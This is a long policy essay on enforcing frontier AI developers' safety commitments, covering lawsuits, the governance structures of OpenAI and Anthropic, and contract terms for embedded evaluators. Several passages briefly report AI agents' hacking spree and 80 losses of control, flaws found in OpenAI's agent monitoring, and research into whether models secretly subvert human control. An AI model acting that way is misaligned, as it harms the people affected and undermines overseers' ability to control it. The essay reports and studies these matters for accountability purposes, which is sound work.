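Suppose a developer would gain $54 million by breaking its commitment, with an even chance of being caught and punished. Its expected cost is $30.5 million, made up of $30 million in lost trust and half of a $1 million penalty, so it breaks the commitment. If punishment also includes an order to give up the profits, the expected gain falls to $27 million and the developer does better by keeping its commitment. In practice, it is hard to work out which profits came from a skipped safeguard, especially if the main gain was a better position in the race.

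An injunction can do more than a fine because it can make the company restore the safeguard. A judge could forbid OpenAI to run certain tests until it had a secure environment, and could hold the company in contempt if it disobeyed. But a lawsuit takes time, and California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, so any order can affect only later tests. The state could ask for a temporary order before trial, though it would have to persuade a judge that waiting was dangerous.

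Investigations also reveal facts the developer has not published. The public learned of the 80 losses of control through the state's complaint. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If so, even a state with power to demand documents may see only part of what happened.

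Publicity can raise R by warning customers, employees and investors, but OpenAI's main answer to the suit limits this effect. If every leading developer has the same problem, a worried customer has no obviously safer company to choose. A court finding that OpenAI broke its own rules would be more damaging than an allegation, because it would distinguish OpenAI from rivals that had kept theirs.

California also has reasons to go easy on the companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway. A year earlier, his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) had announced that the office secured safety concessions in OpenAI's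 restructuring. The lawsuit makes the threat of enforcement more believable, but a later attorney general may be less willing to sue.

Other states can make up for some of that uncertainty. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states together demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI after the attack. A developer would find it harder to satisfy or outlast all of them than California alone.

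Developers cannot repeal these laws, but they can lobby for weaker ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove the duties California imposes without replacing them with anything as strict.

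## Can a company's charter and ownership hold it to its mission?

A developer can bind itself without waiting for legislation by changing who elects its directors. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the power to choose directors to a body that was supposed to put the company's mission first.

### Four places to put the power

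A nonprofit can own or control the business. The nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. The state attorney general can sue them if they don't, but donors and members of the public usually can't. Shareholders can't vote to end the arrangement, but the nonprofit's directors can vote to give up control. The attorney general may go to court to stop them.

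A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, a PBC's directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. But the directors owe no legal duty to the people who are meant to benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing requirement, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million.

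The listing rule makes a big difference to an AI developer. In May 2026 OpenAI was unlisted and worth $852 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, so a 2% stake would have cost about $17 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, soon after it went public. At that price, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares, which a small foundation could afford.

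Winning such a case would be much harder than bringing it. Directors satisfy their duty if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A board that read a careful memo on the arguments for and against releasing a risky model, and then released it, would probably meet this standard.

A PBC can also become an ordinary company. Delaware used to require two-thirds of shareholders' votes for this, but since 2020 the board's approval and a simple majority of shareholders' votes have been enough, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under a similar Nevada law, but had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it.

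A special class of shares is harder to remove. The company can give one class the right to elect directors or veto certain decisions, and the holder can sue if the company ignores that right. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment that harms one class generally needs that class's consent. The charter has to require this consent for mergers too, because in 1989 a Delaware court let a merger replace a class of shares without that class's vote.

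A trust can hold these shares. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can enforce it by suing the trustees. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so the trust agreement has to specify who can enforce it. The agreement also has to specify what vote can change it.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. According to its founding certificate, its technology would benefit the public, and the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person". It soon needed more money than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled, and capped investors' returns. The first investors could get back up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the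 nonprofit. OpenAI reportedly agreed later to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would make it about six times as high after a decade.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete control of the company on paper. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

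The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman and could have kept him out without another vote, but the company would probably have lost its staff. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told OpenAI's executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The others were apparently unwilling to accept that outcome, and once the employees realised this, the board had little bargaining power left.

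In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Its investors wanted a simpler structure. Those who had recently invested $6.6 billion could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and the Japanese company SoftBank later negotiated a right to cut its investment to as little as $20 billion. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were reviewing the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

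OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. The Foundation could get more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. In return, the profit cap disappeared. The Foundation's old claim would have been worth little unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, in which case it might have been worth most of the company. The public therefore gained a valuable asset but gave up most of its protection against the outcome the cap was designed for.

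### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware issued a formal statement that it did not object to the restructuring, and California signed a memorandum with OpenAI. Their conditions overlapped.

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them | Nearly all the same people sat on both boards at first |
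| Duties | On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits | The directors will often decide for themselves whether a question is about safety |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds allow it | The Foundation's board chooses its members |
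| Separation | The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes the company's | The Foundation needs only one other director who is not on the company's board |
| Notice | OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance | Notice does not give them a veto |

OpenAI could have written most of this into its charter without involving a public officer, but then only shareholders or the Foundation could have enforced it, and they could also have agreed to change it. The attorneys general, whom OpenAI doesn't appoint, can sue without owning shares or proving that they have lost money, and they can demand documents before they sue. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, while most private claims expire much sooner.

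The attorneys general had the most leverage before the deal closed, because OpenAI needed them not to block it. If OpenAI breaks the terms now, they have to go to court, and they can decide a case isn't worth the trouble. When California sued over the Hugging Face attack, it named as defendants both the company and the Foundation that is supposed to oversee it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose himself. He had given OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business that enriched them. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. The Free Press Journal reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement had required it to remain purely a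 nonprofit, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

The court never decided who was right about that. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed in August 2024, so the first claim failed if the harm had occurred before August 2021, and the second if it had occurred before August 2022. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives November 2021 as the cut-off for a third claim. Musk argued that he had understood the full change only in 2023, but OpenAI had opened its for-profit arm in 2019.

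Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court considered whether OpenAI had broken its promise. xAI's appeal against OpenAI in the same court is a separate case about trade secrets.

The verdict shows how hard it is for a founder or donor to choose the right moment to sue over a charity's purpose, though it does not establish that they can never enforce it. A company often moves away from its mission in small steps. Someone who sues after the first step may have little harm to point to, since the company can say its purpose hasn't changed. By the time the change is obvious, the deadline for challenging the early steps may have passed. Musk also ran a rival company, and OpenAI's lawyers used this to question his motives.

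A future donor could avoid some of these problems with a written agreement that gives a named body the right to sue, lists the events that count as a breach, and starts a new time limit for suing over each one. A term such as "The company may not raise the profit cap without the donor's consent" would be much easier to enforce than a purpose of benefiting humanity.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

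Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with no nonprofit above it. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. In 2023, Anthropic described a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in which trustees with no financial interest in the company would choose some of its directors. The trustees gained this power in stages, until they could elect a majority of the board.

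The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to change these arrangements. The trustees and shareholders can agree to change them. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders can make changes without the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time because Anthropic expected the need for commitment to increase as its technology became more powerful.

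The shareholder override is a reasonable precaution against trustees who become incompetent or pursue their own aims. But Anthropic did not at first disclose enough for outsiders to judge how easily shareholders could use it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on LessWrong, complained that two trustees had left without being replaced and that the trust had not filled a vacant board seat. Vacancies like these would make the trust a weak check even if its agreement gave it strong powers.

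According to a description also quoted in that post, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither represents the public. Anthropic used a purpose trust rather than a charity, so an attorney general probably has less authority over its trustees than over the directors of OpenAI's Foundation.

### What Anthropic's listing disclosed

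Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made more of its structure public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling stock, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
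| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Bilanz also reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but this probably overstates its power, which is mainly to elect directors who could stop them. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would need four directors willing to do so.

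The founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can outvote all the public shareholders combined.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The earlier worry was that investors might do so, but Google and Amazon now hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. On any question where the Class F share counts, nobody can form a majority without the founders, who already have most of the votes needed for a supermajority. If an override required 75% of those votes, for example, the founders would need about half of the votes they don't hold, or about 70% of them if it required 85%.

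So the trust looks like a fairly strong check on outside investors and a weaker one on the founders, though the founders would still need employees' help to override it. OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's may do the same. But Anthropic employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes should have less to gain personally from overruling the trust.

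According to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the Class F share will lapse once most of the founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader, and Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of America's central bank. Bernanke knows a great deal about crises, but the trustees also need someone who can judge the quality of a safety test.

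Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share to disappear or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, but without the trust, enforcing them would largely depend on shareholders willing to sue.

Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee.

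### When staff and investors want something else

These structures have a poor record in open conflicts. OpenAI's directors lost their dispute with CEO Sam Altman within five days, and the company dropped its profit cap when investors wanted a simpler structure. Ben & Jerry's independent directors eventually lost their seats. Meta's Oversight Board has survived, but it can't stop Meta from changing its policies.

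Anthropic's trust has not yet had to oppose management in public. If it did, a lot of money would be at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings, which average about 243 million shares each, worth some $21.6 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal financial motive but doesn't remove it. Anthropic also owes around $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, or between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. It cannot cancel most of these agreements, even if the directors stop releasing new models.

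Anthropic has the money to wait longer than most companies. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and expected to keep roughly $117 billion from its share sales in November. It has also warned investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the value of their shares, so a shareholder who sued over a costly safety delay would have trouble claiming to have been misled. The money and the warning make it easier for directors to slow down if they want to, but don't require them to.

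Defenders reply that these structures can shape an outcome even when they fail to prevent it. OpenAI's case supports this. An ordinary company could have restructured without satisfying two attorneys general that it was protecting a charity's assets. The Foundation lost the profit cap, but it kept a large stake and the power to appoint directors, which the December 2024 plan would have taken away. OpenAI also had to accept terms that let a safety committee halt a release. Even in 2023, Altman returned without his board seat and accepted an investigation. He regained the seat in March 2024, after the investigators found that his conduct had not required his removal.

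This reply is convincing about 2025, when public officers were involved, but much less so about 2023, when the directors acted alone. Anthropic has copied the safeguard that failed at OpenAI, a board majority that is supposed to put the mission first. It has no public officer with the authority to defend the mission, which is the safeguard that later worked at OpenAI.

A trust or safety board also needs powers it can use without endangering the company. Dismissing a popular chief executive forces every employee to take sides, and the company may not survive. Employees could accept a 60-day delay to one model much more easily. OpenAI's directors also made it easy for staff to side with Altman by not explaining why they dismissed him. Anthropic could give its trustees a narrower power in the charter: "The trustees may delay the release or internal use of any model for up to 60 days by publishing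 their reasons. Nobody may remove or weaken this power, by amendment, merger or any other means, without the trustees' consent. The California attorney general may sue to enforce it." To be sure of the right to sue, the attorney general would probably need a separate agreement with Anthropic, like the one California obtained from OpenAI in 2025.

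## What must an agreement with outside evaluators say to bind the developer?

A safety board or an attorney general can act on a breach only after learning about it, and the developer holds most of the evidence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. These evaluators mainly raise p, the chance that someone outside sees a breach, since they can't fine a developer or block a release. How much they raise it depends on what their agreements let them see and publish.

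### The September pledges

Outside testers used to have weak terms. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that those findings would affect a release. OpenAI later arranged wider outside testing, including tests of GPT-5 for deception. But each test covered a particular capability, and the testers were not based inside the company.

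The Hugging Face attack raised expectations. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

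Both pledges left a lot unspecified. A receptionist and a head of research are both employees, so "employee-like access" means little until someone specifies which employee's access the evaluators get. Freedom from editing still allows a redaction right, which is the developer's contractual right to have stated kinds of information removed from an evaluator's report. A developer could use that right to remove the evidence while leaving every conclusion untouched.

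### The October talks

On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

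Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

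Neither company denied wanting some control, but a right to approve a report gives a developer more power than a right to redact it. If a report needs the developer's approval, the developer can prevent publication by doing nothing. If the developer can only redact, the report still appears, and readers can see that something is missing. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved towards allowing only redaction.

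### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic made its agreement with METR public on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but generally tries to share it when a question depends on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

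Anthropic has two lower tiers for other evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report on these terms. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

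Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, under terms it sets out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing METR's second project, a test of its monitoring, as only "preliminarily agreed".

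A dash in the table means no reported term.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's lower tiers | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | First tier: one narrow subject | Four claims about subversion | One training run, then perhaps monitoring | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Problems in training |
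| Systems | Much as for Anthropic's risk assessors | Limited in the first tier, wider in the second | Selected models, code and data | Checkpoints and records from the run | A handful of models and selected tests | "Deep access", undefined |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share | — | Staff whom OpenAI authorises | — | — | — |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories set in advance | First tier: approval needed. Second tier: redactions only | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Any non-public information, and nothing published on internal-only models | Confidential information |
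| Company attestation | — | — | Needed for staff remarks that Apollo can't verify | General process | General process | General process |
| Right to describe limits | Yes | Second tier: may challenge redactions | Yes | May disclose major redactions | Yes | May disclose major redactions |
| Funding | METR takes no money from AI companies | Anthropic pays Accenture | — | METR takes no money from AI companies | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | — |
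| Duration | — | — | Four months | One run at first | Six weeks | — |
| Termination | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Dispute resolution | METR may object publicly | Second tier: may object publicly | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | Appeal as far as the Foundation's safety committee | OpenAI's general protocol |

The rule on termination could matter more than any other term in the table. If OpenAI could end Transluce's visit in the third week and keep all of Transluce's notes, Transluce's right to publish a report would be worth very little, because it would have hardly anything to report.

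### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

A few days after the pledges, evaluators and other researchers set out their conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 people eventually signed. They asked for independent evaluators with different kinds of expertise, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a highly privileged employee.

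METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to giving an evaluator the access an employee has. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will see only selected models and tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more.

The signatories would accept redactions only through a time-limited process to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's narrow redaction categories for METR seem to follow this approach. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers nearly everything Transluce will learn on site. Apollo has the useful extra protection that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

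Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. The committee can halt a release, so Transluce can reach somebody with the power to act on findings the public isn't allowed to read, though the committee might choose not to act. Reports of METR's agreement with Anthropic don't mention this strength.

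None of the reported terms provides the signatories' protections against retaliation, such as limits on lawsuits and secure funding for an evaluator who reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

A January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, led by Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors assess particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper treated the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers. For the most advanced developers, it set a near-term goal of reaching the second level, at which auditors see more and rely less on the company's word.

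OpenAI's pilots seem closest to the lowest level because they are short and cover selected material. METR's broader access at Anthropic is probably closer to the next level. Evaluators in either arrangement would not reliably catch a company that falsified its records, because they work on the company's machines and mostly see the logs it keeps.

### The path of one unfavourable finding

Suppose monitoring of an unreleased model failed for two weeks while a developer's staff were using it, and an engineer mentions this to an evaluator over lunch.

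At Anthropic, METR's evaluator can ask the engineer for details and look for the logs herself, but Anthropic could block her access to logs that contain customer data. It could also withhold the best account of the failure if its lawyers had investigated under legal privilege. If she has to know the model's architecture to understand what happened, she needs internal approval, which can cause a delay. Anthropic cannot veto METR's written finding but can redact details in the agreed categories. METR can say publicly that the redactions went too far, without revealing what they contained. Unless the contract sets a deadline, a slow review of redactions could also delay the report.

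Apollo's evaluator at OpenAI faces obstacles much earlier. If OpenAI has not authorised the engineer to speak to Apollo, the evaluator must tell the company before the two have a substantive conversation, and the engineer may well decide to say nothing more. The failure must also fall within the agreed claims, models and dates. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can refuse to hand over the logs because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because they look bad.

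If Apollo can't get the logs, it needs a company attestation, a formal statement by the developer confirming a fact that an evaluator learned informally. OpenAI can block publication of the finding by declining to provide one. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the two weeks without monitoring. If Apollo does get the logs, OpenAI can still reduce the detail in the report by redacting the evidence. Apollo may also have to wait for one of its two planned reports to publish the finding.

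Under the current terms, OpenAI can keep a true statement out of the report without disputing it. There is a reasonable case for requiring attestation, because engineers misremember things and a casual remark about a system they don't run could become a damaging public claim. But the evaluator could address this risk by printing the company's answer next to the remark.

The chance that outsiders learn of a breach is roughly

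p = a × d × k,

where a is the chance that the evaluator is allowed to see the evidence, d is the chance that she recognises what it means, and k is the chance that the finding reaches the public in a form people can understand. With invented figures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, p is about 0.17. If the developer gives up every control over publication, k rises to 1 but p only to 0.24. If it instead widens access so that a is 0.9, p rises to about 0.38. Publication rights have attracted much of the argument, but narrow access can do more damage, and readers of the final report are less likely to notice it.

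Evaluators have published some unfavourable findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did "not adequately support its conclusion". METR objected, for instance, that a staff survey had a small sample and that its questions were not detailed enough. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would let an evaluator reveal information it wanted to keep secret, because METR was criticising the reasoning in a report that Anthropic had chosen to write.

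A pilot at OpenAI that ended on 11 August had less generous terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the company's system for monitoring its agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended. Some delay was sensible because OpenAI had flaws to fix, but the public couldn't judge how much was necessary.

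### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Employees often discuss a problem on Slack before anyone writes a formal report, and an evaluator who can't read those messages has to know what to ask for.

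Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's best evidence is a footnote in which OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

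OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is right that no law or industry-wide agreement sets the terms. But it had detailed proposals available, including the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under. The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access before finding out whether OpenAI could provide it.

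The claim that access will deepen has better support. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't finalised the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but says they don't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord without mentioning that commitment. The accord requires much less, so OpenAI can comply with it without meeting Altman's commitment.

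Anthropic's pledge has a gap too. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings free of editorial control, but those in Anthropic's first tier need its permission to publish. Anthropic understandably wants time to build a working relationship with new evaluators, but it should at least set a date or a test for moving them out of the first tier. Otherwise, an evaluator could stay there indefinitely.

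### Terms that would close the gaps

The developer has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, so a contract can't simply let evaluators publish everything. It can limit how long the developer takes, require reasons, and give disputes to somebody else. For example:

"The developer may remove only information in the listed categories, and must explain each removal to the evaluator within 21 days. If the evaluator disagrees, the named arbitrator will decide within 14 days. The evaluator may report what employees tell it, together with the developer's reply. If the developer ends this agreement or withdraws access, the evaluator may announce this at once and publish its findings under the same rules."

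Under this clause the longest delay would be 35 days, about half the delay that followed the summer pilot at OpenAI. An unfixed security flaw might need longer. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and an evaluator could use the same limit.

The arbitrator matters because public objections are a weak substitute. METR can say that Anthropic removed too much, but readers can't tell whether METR is right, since neither side can show them the missing text. An arbitrator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read it and decide. Transluce's appeals go to OpenAI's managers and then to a committee of the Foundation. This is better than no appeal, but the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI.

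The contract should also define access by role. A clause granting "the access of the employee who leads internal risk assessment, except for the items in this list" would be much harder to narrow than one granting "employee-like access". The evaluator should be able to record each refused request, as Transluce plans to do. It should be able to choose some interviewees at random, because a developer that picks them all can leave out the people who know about a problem.

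Even a well-drafted right to publish doesn't oblige the developer to respond to what the evaluator finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. A ban on release until the report is public, like the one in the audit clause suggested for the White House accord, would help and would also give the developer less reason to delay the redactions. Someone other than the evaluator should be able to enforce the ban, because the evaluator may not want to sue a company whose cooperation it needs.

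### Pressures that a contract can't remove

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer might not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it, even if the contract protects everything the evaluator has already written.

METR and Redwood have been unusually open about the limits on their access and OpenAI's influence on their report. OpenAI first offered them two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The visit grew to six days over three trips, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions,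 nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced some of their judgement calls.

These evaluators were worried about losing access, not income, and perhaps about other evaluators losing it too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies. Transluce is in a similar position, since it will write its first report while it is still negotiating the terms of the next visit. This doesn't show that it will soften its report, but a contract signed now for both visits would reduce the temptation.

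Financial ties between the developer and the evaluator make the problem worse. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories say that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, so Accenture appears to fail that condition. Faculty may still do careful technical work, but Accenture's managers would know that an unfavorable report could upset a client of the whole firm.

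It is also unclear how independent Goodfire is. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence of independence. But the main audience for its assessments will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public an independent check.

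Auditors can report much more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was complying, and the plants cut their pollution.

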